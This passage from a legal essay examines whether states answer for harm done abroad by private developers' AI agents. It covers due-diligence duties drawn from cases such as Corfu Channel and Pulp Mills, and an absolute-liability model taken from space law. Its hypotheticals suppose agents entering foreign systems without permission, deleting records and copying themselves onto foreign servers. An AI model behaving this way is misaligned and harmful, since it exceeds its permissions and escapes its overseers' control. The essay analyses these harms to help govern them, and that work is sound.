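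One reasonable worry is that attribution rewards governments for keeping their distance. In *State Responsibility for the Unlawful Conduct of Armed Groups*, Eatwell objects that the effective control test lets states that sponsor terrorism or international crimes avoid direct responsibility by keeping their proxies at arm's length. A government could do the same with AI developers, for example by buying the results of intrusive agents while taking care never to learn or decide how the company gets them.

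The worry is mostly misplaced for ordinary supervision. An inspector who reads test results, or a regulator who refuses a licence, isn't directing an operation abroad. Even the power to shut down a dangerous agent is not obviously effective control of everything the agent does before someone uses that power. A state becomes exposed to responsibility when its officials make operational decisions, such as which systems an agent may enter or whether a particular run should continue. A government might therefore hesitate to give officials inside a company authority over those decisions, even where that would be safest.

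Replacing effective control with overall control would make this worse. More developers' conduct could be attributed to states, but the first governments held responsible would be those that funded safety work and helped to plan it, while a government that left its companies alone would be no more liable than before. States that want close supervision could avoid the problem by agreeing in a treaty that inspections and emergency shutdowns do not count as direction or control. They could also keep a separate duty to prevent harm, so that a government that chose not to supervise its companies would still have to explain why.

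## Fourth view: states answer for failing to prevent harm

Even if no official was involved in what a developer's agent did abroad, the developer's home state may have broken international law by failing to take reasonable measures to prevent it. The injured government then doesn't have to prove who instructed or controlled the company.

The ICJ endorsed this reasoning in July 2025, in an advisory opinion on climate change. Some participants had argued that states couldn't be responsible for greenhouse gases that private companies emit. The court replied that states have a duty to regulate those companies with due diligence. A state that fails to do so is responsible for its own omission, whether or not the companies' emissions can be attributed to it.

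The court was discussing the environment, though, and due diligence is only a measure of how hard a state must try to perform some other duty. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021), in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, notes that lawyers conventionally treat due diligence as part of primary rules, and that the ILC Articles have no provision on it. He proposes a general secondary rule that would help decide when states are responsible for private conduct, but he offers it as a direction for future practice.

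For now, the injured government has to find a primary rule, and there are two candidates in the case law. The rule from the *Corfu Channel* case covers almost any kind of harm but depends on what the state knew. The duty to prevent environmental harm applies even when there is only a risk of harm, but it doesn't cover opening a government's files, because that doesn't harm the environment.

### Mines in the Corfu Channel

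In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters off the Greek island of Corfu. More than forty sailors died. Nobody proved that Albania or anyone else had laid the mines.

The ICJ held Albania responsible anyway in 1949. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and its lookouts could hardly have missed a minelaying operation. The court concluded from this, and not merely from Albania's control of the waters, that Albania must have known about the mines. It also found that Albania had time to warn the ships and did nothing. The court said every state has an obligation not to allow its territory knowingly to be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". Albania had to pay about £844,000.

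That sentence doesn't limit the rule to mines or physical damage. A government that learned a company's agent was inside a foreign ministry's servers and let it carry on overnight would be in much the same position as Albania. The court also accepted that a victim often can't get direct proof from territory another state controls, and may therefore rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, which would help the ministry.

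An agent can finish an intrusion before any official hears of it, which weakens this view. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, holds that states must act against harmful operations from their territory once they know of them. Most of its experts did not accept a duty to take preventive measures against operations that nobody has discovered yet. On that reading, the *Corfu Channel* rule would require a government to stop an agent but not to test the model beforehand. The intrusion must also have violated a right of the injured state, and governments disagree about whether remotely opening files without damaging anything violates sovereignty.

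### From smelter fumes to the climate

The environmental duty goes back to a dispute over a private smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about eleven miles from the US border. In the 1920s its sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia valley into Washington State. According to UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the fumes damaged crops, trees and soil. In 1935 Canada and the United States agreed to send the dispute to three arbitrators, whose decisions appear in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941).

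In 1938 the arbitrators awarded the United States $78,000. In their final decision, in 1941, they held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The rule applied only if the case was serious and the evidence clear and convincing. They also imposed operating rules on the smelter and provided for compensation if it obeyed them and still caused damage.

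*Trail Smelter* has two limits as a precedent for a claim about a private AI developer, even though it looks ideal. First, Canada had in effect agreed beforehand to answer for the damage, so the arbitrators never had to decide how careful its officials had been. Second, the arbitrators refused to award the United States money for the violation of its sovereignty, because they read the 1935 agreement as not covering it. This second limit matters if an AI agent opens a government's files without altering or deleting them, since the government may have suffered little beyond the violation of its sovereignty.

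In 2001 the International Law Commission turned the idea into articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities, which are separate from the ILC Articles on state responsibility. They cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm in another country. The state where the activity takes place must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm, or at least to minimise the risk. States have not made the articles a treaty, and the articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". An AI system that runs a chemical plant could fall within that phrase, but copying files from a server almost certainly doesn't.

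In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the ICJ applied a similar duty to a government that had taken some action. Uruguay had authorised two foreign companies to build pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina, and one of the mills went into operation. Argentina complained of pollution. The court found that Uruguay had breached its duty to inform and notify before authorising the mills, but that Argentina had not proved a breach of the duty to prevent pollution. It granted Argentina a declaration of the first breach but no compensation.

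The court's description of due diligence has remained in use since the dispute. A state must adopt appropriate rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and exercise administrative control over public and private operators, for instance by monitoring them. A government that passed an excellent AI law but had no inspectors would not meet this standard.

The closest precedent for private technology companies is *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion from the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). A private company may mine the seabed beyond national waters only if a state sponsors it. Nauru and Tonga were each sponsoring a company, and Nauru wanted the chamber's opinion on the law before going further (American Society of International Law, 2011).

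The chamber held that a sponsoring state must "ensure" that its contractor follows the rules. The state has to use adequate means and do its utmost, but it doesn't have to guarantee the result, so a breach by the contractor does not automatically make it liable. The chamber explained this as a compromise between making states liable for every violation by a private person, which it considered unreasonable, and relying only on the rule that private conduct isn't attributable to the state, which it considered equally unsatisfactory. The standard is stricter for riskier activities (mining is riskier than prospecting) and can rise as knowledge improves.

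All of this rested on a treaty that states had accepted, and no treaty makes states sponsor AI developers. The climate opinion is more relevant where no treaty applies, because the ICJ relied partly on custom. The court held that the customary duty to prevent harm covers the climate system, which everyone's combined emissions harm. Some participants had argued that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to another, like the fumes from Trail. States must regulate private operators, and monitor and enforce the rules effectively. An advisory opinion doesn't bind states, but Slaughter and May, a London law firm, expects this one to be particularly influential because all fifteen judges agreed.

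The opinion therefore extended the duty from a single chimney to the whole atmosphere, but applied it only to the environment. A lawyer who wants to apply it to AI has to argue that environmental harm is just one example of a broader duty to prevent serious harm of any kind to other states. This is a respectable argument, because the court traced the environmental duty partly to *Corfu Channel*, a case that had nothing to do with pollution. No international court has yet accepted it for software.

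### What triggers the duty

A state doesn't have to prevent harm that nobody could have expected. Under *Corfu Channel*, the claimant must show that the state knew or must have known of the danger. For the environmental duty, a foreseeable risk is enough. The ICJ also expects states to actively seek the scientific information they need to assess a risk. A government therefore can't avoid responsibility by choosing not to ask developers what their models do.

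The harm must also be significant, which the court judges by considering probability and severity together. The Commission's prevention articles similarly cover activities with a high probability of significant harm and those with a low probability of disaster. A model capable of shutting down a foreign power grid could qualify on severity even if nobody thinks it likely to do so, if the duty covers this kind of harm at all.

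A model that regularly opens files it has no permission to open is a harder case, because the harm is likely but often small. The climate opinion partly addresses this, since it holds that states must assess the cumulative effects of activities that look insignificant in isolation but can create a significant risk in combination. If a million customers are running agents with the same fault, a regulator shouldn't dismiss it because each incident is minor.

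Finally, the state must be able to do something about the risk. The court expects more of states with more money and expertise, but does not fully excuse poorer ones. The seabed chamber was warier of lower standards for poorer countries because it feared that companies would seek out lenient sponsor states. AI developers could do the same. Capacity is hardly an obstacle for the United States, but a small country that only hosts rented servers may know little about what runs on them.

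### What a careful government would do

If the duty does apply, and a company in the state's territory trains models as capable as any in existence, the cases suggest four measures for the state.

**Licensing.** The Commission's prevention articles require prior authorisation for a hazardous activity and for any major change to it. For AI, such a change might be a large new training run or giving an internal model access to the internet. Customary international law probably doesn't oblige states to use licences, because they have some freedom in how they regulate. A government that prefers inspections and heavy fines could still be diligent, but it has to know what each company is running.

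In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ treated an environmental impact assessment as a requirement of general international law for industrial projects that may cause significant damage across a border. The natural counterpart for AI is a test of whether a model breaks into systems, copies itself or ignores limits on its permissions. The test should come before risky internal use as well as before sale, because an agent can reach a foreign server from the developer's own offices. But the court left the content of an assessment largely to each state, so a government could set an easy test and claim to have complied.

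**Incident reporting.** Officials can't exercise vigilance over events that they never hear about. A developer would have to report promptly when an agent entered a system without permission, even if it did no damage. The prevention articles also require a state to warn other states that an emergency may affect, so the report shouldn't stay in the regulator's files. Each report makes the next incident easier to foresee, which means that an excuse available to the government after one intrusion may be gone after a similar one. (How much the US government knew by mid-2026 matters for the Australian portal for this reason.)

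If an operator breaks the conditions of its authorisation, the Commission expects the state to withdraw that authorisation where necessary. For AI agents, a power to withdraw that takes three months to use is nearly useless, so developers would need a shutdown mechanism that somebody can use at any hour.

A government that had all of these measures working properly would probably have met its duty, even if an agent escaped. Without any of them, it would find it hard to show that it had done its best.

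### Do states already have to regulate AI?

Druzin and colleagues combine the precautionary principle with the right to life to argue that states are responsible for failing to prevent harm, at least where AI might cause human extinction. Their argument depends on the claims that the precautionary principle has spread beyond the environment and that it obliges states to act rather than merely permitting them to. They draw the content of that obligation from the right to life, which requires states to set up a legal framework for licensing, running, securing and supervising dangerous activities, including those of private companies.

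The claim that precaution has become general law is the weakest step. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite a 2006 World Trade Organization panel, which found that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general or customary law. They also cite the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who thinks that in general international law it applies only to the environment. The seabed chamber saw a "trend" towards custom but did not find that the custom exists.

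The ICJ's climate opinion doesn't justify this step. The court said precaution guides how much care a state must take in its duty to prevent environmental harm. It used precaution to make that existing duty stricter but did not use it to create a duty in a new field.

It is also uncertain what precaution would require. James Crawford, who steered the ILC Articles to completion, described a version that only justifies regulation of uncertain risks. A government could use it to defend an AI law against a trade complaint, but nobody could use it to force a government to pass one. Druzin and colleagues want developers to have to prove their products are safe. They concede that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks enough international support, and in *Pulp Mills* the ICJ declined to read such a reversal into the treaty at issue.

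The right to life provides a better foundation, because courts already apply it to dangers from private activity and even from nature. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip near Istanbul and killed 39 people living beside it. The European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible because an expert report had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier and they had done too little. A government would be in a comparable position if it ignored a report that a particular AI model could help sabotage hospitals.

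Extinction is different because there is no equivalent of the report about the tip. Druzin and colleagues reply that a threat need not be imminent, citing *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), a complaint by Torres Strait islanders about rising seas in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered harm ten to fifteen years away. But the islanders lost on the right to life because the committee thought Australia still had time to protect them, although it found violations of other rights.

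Foreign victims face a further obstacle. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted in 2017 that a state can owe duties to people abroad who are harmed by activities on its territory. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to accept such duties for greenhouse gas emissions. The United States has long maintained that its obligations under the main UN treaty on civil and political rights stop at its own territory. The argument probably still establishes that a state must act when it has specific and credible evidence that an AI system could kill people within its jurisdiction. That duty is important but much narrower than an obligation to regulate AI because it might one day end humanity.

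### Objections to the duty

**A state that takes proper care owes nothing for harm that happens anyway.** A government may license developers, test their models well and keep the power to shut a model down quickly, and an AI agent may still get into a foreign hospital's network. Because the state was not careless, the hospital's government has no claim against it. The seabed treaty explicitly exempts a state from liability for damage by its contractor if the state took all reasonable measures.

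Careful regulation includes a way for victims to be paid. ITLOS's list of the sponsoring state's own obligations includes making sure that victims of pollution can seek compensation. If the same duty applied to AI, the home state would have to give foreigners access to a court that can order the developer to pay. This would not help victims if the developer were bankrupt. The state itself would then have to pay only if states had agreed to liability without breach.

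A state that carelessly fails to prevent harm may still owe no compensation. The ICJ requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the wrongful act and the injury before it awards compensation. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, it ordered none for Serbia's failure to prevent the killings, because it could not conclude that Serbian efforts would have averted them. To be compensated for harm caused by an AI agent, a government would similarly have to show that the missing test or inspection would have prevented it. Without that proof, it could still obtain a declaration that the other state breached its duty, and insist on better regulation.

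**The duty's requirements for AI are unsettled.** In the climate case, the court could rely on decades of work by the UN's climate panel and on treaties with fairly detailed obligations. The *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of scientists first published in 2025, is the nearest equivalent to the panel's work, but researchers still disagree about basic matters such as how to test whether a model is safe. A government can therefore plausibly say it chose one of several reasonable approaches.

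The objection is fair for borderline cases, but due diligence has always depended on the circumstances. A court can see that a government required no tests of a model without knowing what the ideal test would be. The ICJ also said that non-binding norms can provide the standards for judging a state's care. The voluntary AI principles of the OECD and UNESCO might therefore help a court decide what a careful government would have done.

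**Some states deny that the duty exists for digital harm.** This is the most serious of the three objections. In a 2021 statement on international law in cyberspace, the United States said it had not identified the state practice and legal conviction needed to make due diligence a general obligation. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have expressed similar doubts about a rule for cyber operations. UN experts from twenty countries agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber acts, but they listed this as a voluntary norm.

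Australia, by contrast, has said that a state should take reasonable steps to end an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory if it is aware of the act and able to end it. So Australia and the state it would complain to about the portal disagree on whether the duty exists. Even Australia's wording may be too narrow to cover its own case, because a private company's intrusion is not normally an *internationally* wrongful act.

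Supporters reply that a general rule doesn't need to be proved again for each new technology. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and the African Union all accept that due diligence applies in cyberspace. An older precedent comes from the US Civil War, when private British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy, among them the *Alabama*. In 1872 arbitrators made Britain pay $15.5 million for failing to use due diligence to stop them. However, Britain had accepted that standard in the treaty that set up the arbitration, which weakens the precedent.

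The reply is convincing for an operation that a government knows about and could stop. If Albania had to warn ships about mines, it would be strange to let a government say nothing while it watches an agent empty a foreign ministry's servers. The evidence for a duty to regulate AI developers in advance is much weaker. To find such a duty, a court would have to apply the demanding part of environmental law to a different kind of harm, against the stated view of the country where many of the largest developers are based.

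### Could a government leave the watching to machines?

A regulator with a few hundred staff can't read the logs of millions of agents, so it will want software to do much of the monitoring. If the software misses an intrusion, the non-transfer principle prevents the government from blaming the software. But due diligence already prevents this, because officials chose the software and decided to trust it.

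Non-binding norms can inform the standard of care, so an injured government could cite UNESCO's statement that AI can never replace ultimate human responsibility. It could argue that a state was not diligent if it let an automated test determine which models to release and no official could understand or overrule the result. The expert group's version of the principle is less useful because it concerns weapons, as does the duty to prevent violations in paragraph 4 of Box V.

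The principle is better read as requiring that somebody have the information, the authority and enough time to step in. It shouldn't be read as a ban on automated oversight, since software may notice in seconds what an inspector would find in a month, and a tired official who approves two hundred test reports in a morning isn't exercising much responsibility. A court could use this requirement to decide whether a government had been careful, but only after finding that the government owed the other state a duty of care.

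## Fifth view: states should bear absolute liability, as in space law

Space law holds states to a stricter standard than due diligence. If a private company's rocket drops a fuel tank on a foreign town, the state it took off from has to pay for the damage, even if that state's inspectors did everything right. On the fifth view, states should accept a similar rule for AI.

### Responsibility and liability in space

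The space rules came out of a Cold War compromise. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted companies to operate there too. They agreed to let companies in and make states responsible for them. The UN General Assembly put this in a 1963 declaration that also made launching states liable for damage. According to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, on the same day the Assembly asked its outer space committee to draft a liability convention.

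The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 (reprinted in United Nations, 2002) made both ideas binding. Under Article VI, states bear "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. The "appropriate" state must also authorise private activities and supervise them continually. This departs from the usual rule on private conduct, though lawyers disagree about how far. Some think a company's breach of the treaty automatically counts as the state's breach, while others think the state only has to make sure the company complies. The treaty defines neither "national activities" nor the "appropriate" state.

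Article VII concerns damage, and it applies whether or not anyone broke a rule. The Liability Convention of 1972, which expands on it, defines a launching state as one that launches a space object or procures the launch, or one from whose territory or facility the object is launched. If a Kenyan ministry pays a US company to launch a satellite from New Zealand, all three countries may well be launching states. When several states qualify, they are jointly and severally liable, which means that the victim can claim the whole sum from any of them, and that state can then recover shares from the others.

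How strict the liability is depends on where the damage happens. A launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. Redigonda's *Space Liability* explains that lawyers usually justify this by the high risk of space activities, and that the claimant needs to prove only the causal link. When one state's satellite hits another's in orbit, the launching state is liable only for its own fault or that of people for whom it is responsible. The distinction is sensible because people on the ground, unlike satellite operators, have not chosen to take part in a risky business.

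Even under absolute liability, a launching state is excused to the extent that it proves gross negligence, or intent to cause damage, by the claimant state or the people it represents. There is no exception for the acts of outsiders, so if hackers crashed a satellite into a city, the launching state would still owe compensation. The Convention sets no upper limit on compensation. It defines "damage" as death, injury or other harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. It doesn't cover damage to a launching state's own nationals.

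### How a claim works

*Autonomizing Outer Space* (2024), a study of AI in spacecraft, notes that only governments can bring these claims. A farmer with a ruined barn therefore has to persuade their government to act. The government presents the claim through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage or of identifying the launching state. It doesn't have to go through the launching state's courts first, which may save years. But it can't use the Convention while someone is pursuing a claim for the same damage in those courts.

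If the two governments haven't settled after a year, either can demand a Claims Commission. Each appoints one member and they choose the chair together. A government can't block the commission by refusing to appoint its member, because the chair then sits alone. Unless both sides have agreed that the award will be binding, they only have to consider it in good faith. When the General Assembly approved the Convention in 1971, by 93 votes to none, Canada, which later became the first state to make a claim, was one of four states that abstained, partly because it wanted awards to be binding.

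Governments pass much of the cost on to operators through national law. *Artículo VII*, a reference entry on the treaty article, lists space statutes in countries including Sweden, France, Russia and the United Kingdom. Britain's Outer Space Act of 1986 requires operators to hold a licence and to indemnify the government against claims. Insurers would not cover the indemnity when it was unlimited, and the government later began to cap it. In the United States, Congress adopted a scheme in 1988 that required launch companies to insure against the maximum probable loss, up to $500 million for claims by outsiders. The government undertook to ask Congress for money to cover claims above the insured amount, up to a further limit. In both countries, a foreign victim's government deals with the state, which then deals with the company and its insurers.

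### Cosmos 954

In September 1977, the Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954, a satellite carrying a nuclear reactor. It began behaving abnormally within weeks. On 24 January 1978 it broke up over Canada and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Soldiers and nuclear experts searched for the pieces until October. According to Canada's statement of claim, reproduced by the Japanese space agency (JAXA) in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), all but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, and some could have killed a person.

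The operation cost almost C$14 million, but Canada claimed only C$6,041,174.70. Schwartz and Berlin (1982), in *After the Fall*, explain that the government left out whatever it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway. It also left out the cost of American help.

Canada had difficulty meeting the definition of damage because the debris had not killed anyone or hit a building. The government argued that radioactive fragments had damaged property by making the land unfit for use. On this argument, the search and clean-up were reasonable steps to limit the damage. Canada also argued that the satellite had violated its sovereignty merely by entering its airspace, and that absolute liability had become a general principle of law for high-risk activities. Schwartz and Berlin consider the claim based on entry alone extremely weak.

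In April 1981, after three rounds of talks, the Soviet Union agreed to pay Canada C$3 million. *Canada settles with Russia for satellite crash* (Cohen, 1981) gives the sum as $2.55 million, presumably in US dollars, and says it was less than half of the claim. The protocol, published by the Government of Canada (1981), calls the payment a "full and final settlement" of all matters connected with the satellite's disintegration. The Soviet Union paid without admitting that it had to, since the protocol mentions neither liability nor the Convention.

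Canada recovered about a fifth of what the operation had cost. *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* (1989) nevertheless warns against concluding that the Convention gives victims too little, because the negotiators also considered earlier lump-sum settlements and the politics of the talks. The Soviet government was slow to answer even basic questions about the reactor, but under absolute liability Canada never had to prove that anyone had designed it carelessly. This advantage matters for AI because a foreign government would probably find a developer's logs and test results just as hard to get.

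### Which state launched the model?

Suppose a California company trains a model in Norway and runs it on servers in Ireland. A customer in Brazil gives the model a task, and the model wipes the records of a Kenyan hospital. If states had copied the Liability Convention for AI, Kenya would first have to work out which state had "launched" the model.

| Candidate | Closest match in space law | In its favour | Against it |
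|---|---|---|---|
| State of training (Norway) | State whose territory or facility the launch uses | Large training runs are rare and need a lot of power, so officials can find and license them | It may have no control over the finished model |
| State of the company's seat (United States) | State that supervises a private operator under Article VI | It can order the company to change or withdraw the model | The company could move |
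| State of the data centre (Ireland) | State whose facility the launch uses | It can have the servers switched off | It may not know what is running on them |
| State of deployment (Brazil) | State that procures the launch | The task began there | It knows least about the model, and may itself be the victim's state |

Space law offers no single answer either. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) notes that both the state where a launch takes place and the state where a private operator is incorporated can be liable. The simplest solution for Kenya would be to treat all four states as launching states and make them jointly and severally liable. But Ireland could then have to pay the whole bill for a model its officials might never have heard of. It would have good reason to demand an indemnity from every data centre, or to stop hosting them.

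I think the state where the company has its headquarters should be liable first. It usually has the most power over the developer throughout the model's life, and claimants can identify it fairly easily. The state where the model was trained could share liability if its officials had licensed the training run. A state that merely hosted servers would be liable only if it had commissioned the task or ignored a request to shut it down. Victims would lose some of their choice of which state to claim against, but states with small regulators would be more likely to sign.

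Moving a company's seat is less of a loophole if the treaty determines the liable state at the time of release. A launching state remains one even after the satellite changes owner. In 2003 the Netherlands told the UN that it was not the launching state of satellites that a Dutch company had acquired in orbit, though it accepted responsibility under Article VI for operating them. An AI treaty would need a similar rule for companies that buy models, and probably another for major updates, since developers keep changing models after release in ways that nobody can change a satellite.

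### Openly released weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download the model, alter it and run it. Releasing a model this way is much like launching a satellite, because the developer can't call it back. But a satellite remains one object in one orbit, while people can make thousands of altered copies of a downloaded model and run them on computers in every country.

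A direct copy of the Convention would make the releasing state liable for every copy of an openly released model, including one whose safeguards a stranger had removed years later. With no exception for the acts of outsiders, this liability would be close to unlimited, and governments would probably respond by banning open release or licensing it very strictly. Some people would welcome that, but others would object that researchers and small companies abroad rely on these models.

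The alternative is to shift liability to the state of whoever substantially changes a model. This seems fairer, but it helps only if the victim can discover who that was. Canadian searchers found a satellite fragment with Cyrillic letters, but an agent that deletes a database may leave nothing that identifies the model, let alone the person who altered it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an open US model and spreads false health advice. Tran writes that the firm's liability may be relatively clear, but the foreign developer's remains unsettled.

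A treaty could make the releasing state liable for damage that the model could have done as published, and the modifier's state liable for damage that depended on the changes. Experts would have to test both versions, which would be slow and expensive and would bring back some of the disputes that absolute liability is supposed to avoid.

### Stolen data and lost control

If an agent shuts down a hospital's ventilators and patients die, space law's definition of damage is easy to apply. Deleted records are harder, because a lawyer has to show that data are property. Copied files are harder still, because a ministry whose files are copied keeps the originals and loses only their secrecy.

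Canada's claim suggests a partial answer. Like contaminated land, a server that an intruder has entered may be unfit for use until someone has checked it, and the cost of checking is a reasonable expense for limiting the damage. A ministry could therefore claim for investigators, new passwords and days of lost service, but it would have trouble claiming for the intrusion itself. Australia was in a similar position in July 1979, when debris from the American space station Skylab fell on its territory. NASA's general counsel had promised that the United States would pay for damage, but nobody reported any harm to people or property, and Australia made no claim, as Schwartz and Berlin recount.

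Loss of control raises a similar problem. If a model copies itself onto foreign servers and then does nothing, it has crossed one of the proposed red lines, but the only damage so far is the cost of finding and deleting the copies. The 1978 search for debris is a good precedent for recovering that cost. A government that hands nuclear launch authority to an AI system may cause no damage, and a liability rule would not apply until a missile was launched.

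For red lines, Article VI is the more useful part of the space regime because it doesn't depend on damage. If an AI treaty prohibited self-replication and included a clause like Article VI, a company that crossed that line could put its home state in breach the same day, on the stronger reading of the article. A treaty could also define damage more broadly, for instance by setting a fixed sum for unauthorised entry into a government system. States would have to adopt such a definition deliberately, because the 1972 definition doesn't cover this.

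### Fault, misuse and the clock

Space law's stricter rule for people on the ground also needs an equivalent. Absolute liability could apply to damage to hospitals, ministries and bystanders that had no dealings with the agent, and fault liability to damage between companies whose agents trade or negotiate with each other. *Space AI* (2025), a survey of AI in space technology, notes that legal responsibility can usually be traced to a launching state or operator, but that it is unclear how to establish fault or negligence when an opaque model makes an unexpected decision. Absolute liability avoids that problem because nobody has to explain the decision.

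The exception for a claimant's gross negligence would matter more for computers than it has for satellites, because a ministry can install updates and choose decent passwords, while a town can do little to protect itself from falling debris. Home states would argue in nearly every case that the victim had neglected its security. A treaty should probably require something close to recklessness before it reduces compensation, or small countries with poor security would rarely get paid.

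Deliberate misuse by a customer is a harder case. If the Brazilian customer had ordered the attack on the hospital, a treaty modelled on the 1972 Convention would still make the United States pay, just as the Convention would make a launching state pay for damage done by a hijacked satellite. That is harsh, though the United States could try to recover the money from the customer. The one-year deadline for claims would need less adjustment. Intruders often go unnoticed for months, but under the Convention the deadline runs from the day a government learns, or should have learned, of the damage and the identity of the launching state.

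### Lawyers who have considered the model

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Geiss (2016) told a 2016 CCW meeting of experts that states could adopt strict liability for autonomous weapons, and cited the Outer Space Treaty and the Liability Convention as precedents. An army knows that such a weapon may do something unexpected, even if it doesn't know what, which Geiss called "predictable unpredictability". He argued that a state that benefits from the weapon should therefore be liable when the risk materialises. He wanted strict liability to complement duties of prevention, and thought lawyers needed to consider how it could work for systems designed to cause damage.

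That reservation is less serious for civilian AI, because no one expects a hospital to accept damage as part of a product's normal use. But his argument from benefit is weaker there. An army gains directly from the weapon it fields, whereas most of the gain from a company's AI agent goes to shareholders and customers, and the company's home state gets taxes and perhaps some prestige.

In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) also argues that states should pay when an autonomous weapon causes a serious violation of IHL and nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. She argues that states can afford to pay and are best placed to ensure that the weapons comply with the law. Paying might also discourage them from using such weapons too much. Her proposal still requires a violation of IHL, so it is narrower than liability for any damage. She recognizes that states now tend to avoid accepting liability. In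 1988 a US warship with a partly automated combat system shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The United States eventually paid the families without accepting legal liability, much as the Soviet Union did for the satellite.

For AI in general, Tran is more sceptical about the state's role. She examines schemes for vaccine injuries, financial crises and nuclear accidents, and sees a good case for compensation without proof of fault. But commercial interests drive most AI development, whereas vaccines protect the public, so governments that underwrite AI losses risk "socializing losses while leaving profits privatized". She notes far fewer scholars support schemes that the state fully underwrites, except where governments are deeply involved in the activity or benefit directly from it.

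A model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a US group that campaigns on AI risk, would declare the development of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously. The bill thus applies the idea behind the non-transfer principle and the strictness of space law, but it holds companies liable rather than states.

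### Why states accepted this for space

In the 1960s very few states could launch anything, and nearly all launches were government projects. The superpowers accepted responsibility for private companies when hardly any were launching. Launches were also infrequent, and other governments could watch them. When Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, fell on Canada's Northwest Territories, North American stations tracked its descent, and the Soviet Union had already reported its launch to the UN. The people living where it fell were not at fault.

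The number of actors depends on which AI systems the rule covers. Millions of people run agents, but few companies train the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute restricts its bill to general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and capable of catastrophic harm, and describes the developers it covers as a small number of companies. States could use a similar threshold, but they would have to revise it often because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

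Training runs of that size are still fairly rare, but the finished model is used constantly, and it opens files and deletes records during use. A state that launches ten rockets a year can review each launch, but a state whose companies run billions of AI tasks would be liable for far more than it could review. Detection is an even bigger problem, because a model produces nothing as visible as the flash of a rocket launch.

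The comparison with space law is strongest on the innocence of victims. A hospital in Nairobi did not choose to be part of a Californian company's experiment, just as a trapper by Great Slave Lake did not choose to be part of the Soviet naval programme. The comparison fails for a foreign business that bought the agent, gave it full access to its own network and was then harmed by it. States could exclude customers' claims, much as the Convention excludes those of foreigners who take part in a launch.

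Private companies now launch most satellites, and some satellites carry AI, neither of which was true in 1972. *Artificial Intelligence, Space Liability and Regulation for the Future* (Bratu and Freeland, 2022) compares how national laws handle liability for such satellites in countries including Australia, South Korea and the Netherlands. States have kept the treaty rules during this change, which is mildly encouraging for the fifth view, although it is easier for states to keep existing rules than to agree to new ones.

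### The bill, and who would sign for it

A finance ministry's first reaction would be that nobody knows how large the bill could be. Satellites do most of their damage in one place, but a fault in a popular model could hit thousands of networks in an afternoon. The Liability Convention has no cap, which was tolerable when the likely victim was a field. (Before 1979 the only recorded casualty of falling space debris was apparently a Cuban cow.)

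A cap on liability would make states' exposure manageable. Tran describes how the Paris Convention, a nuclear treaty, provides compensation in three layers: at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the national level and €300 million from participating states together. An AI treaty could use the same layers with different amounts. Insurers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident from decades of experience, but they have no comparable record for an AI agent that escapes its developer's control, so any figure would be partly a guess. A cap would also leave victims of the worst disasters without full compensation.

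States could spread the cost by maintaining a common fund. Victims would receive money quickly, and governments could argue later about who should replenish it. The fund would also cover cases in which nobody can identify the model, which liability alone cannot do. International oil pollution funds already collect contributions from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea. An AI fund could similarly charge developers according to the computing power they use, which would address much of Tran's worry about taxpayers.

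Companies would have less reason to be careful if they knew that their government would pay for their mistakes. To remedy this, a home state could compensate the foreign victim and then recover the money from the developer, as Britain can from a satellite operator. It could also refuse a licence to any developer without insurance. Insurers would charge more for reckless testing, and officials facing a large bill would have a strong reason to inspect developers. The state would lose money only when the damage exceeded what the company and its insurers could pay, and victims would most need the state to pay in those cases.

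Absolute liability also gives governments a reason to hide incidents, since they can avoid paying only if causation isn't proved. A treaty would therefore need a rule that if a state withholds the relevant logs, the commission presumes its company's model caused the damage. The commission's awards would also have to be binding, because states could argue for years over a recommended award for damage worth billions.

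I doubt that caps and funds would be enough to bring in the states that matter most. The United States doubts even the duty of due diligence in cyberspace, so it is unlikely to accept liability without fault. Tran expects rivalry between the United States and China to make any agreement on liability difficult, because each wants to keep its advantage and distrusts what the other discloses. The superpowers agreed to the space treaties despite their rivalry, but each feared the other's debris about as much as it feared paying for its own. In AI, a handful of countries host most of the leading developers, and nearly all other countries would be more likely to suffer harm than to owe compensation for it.

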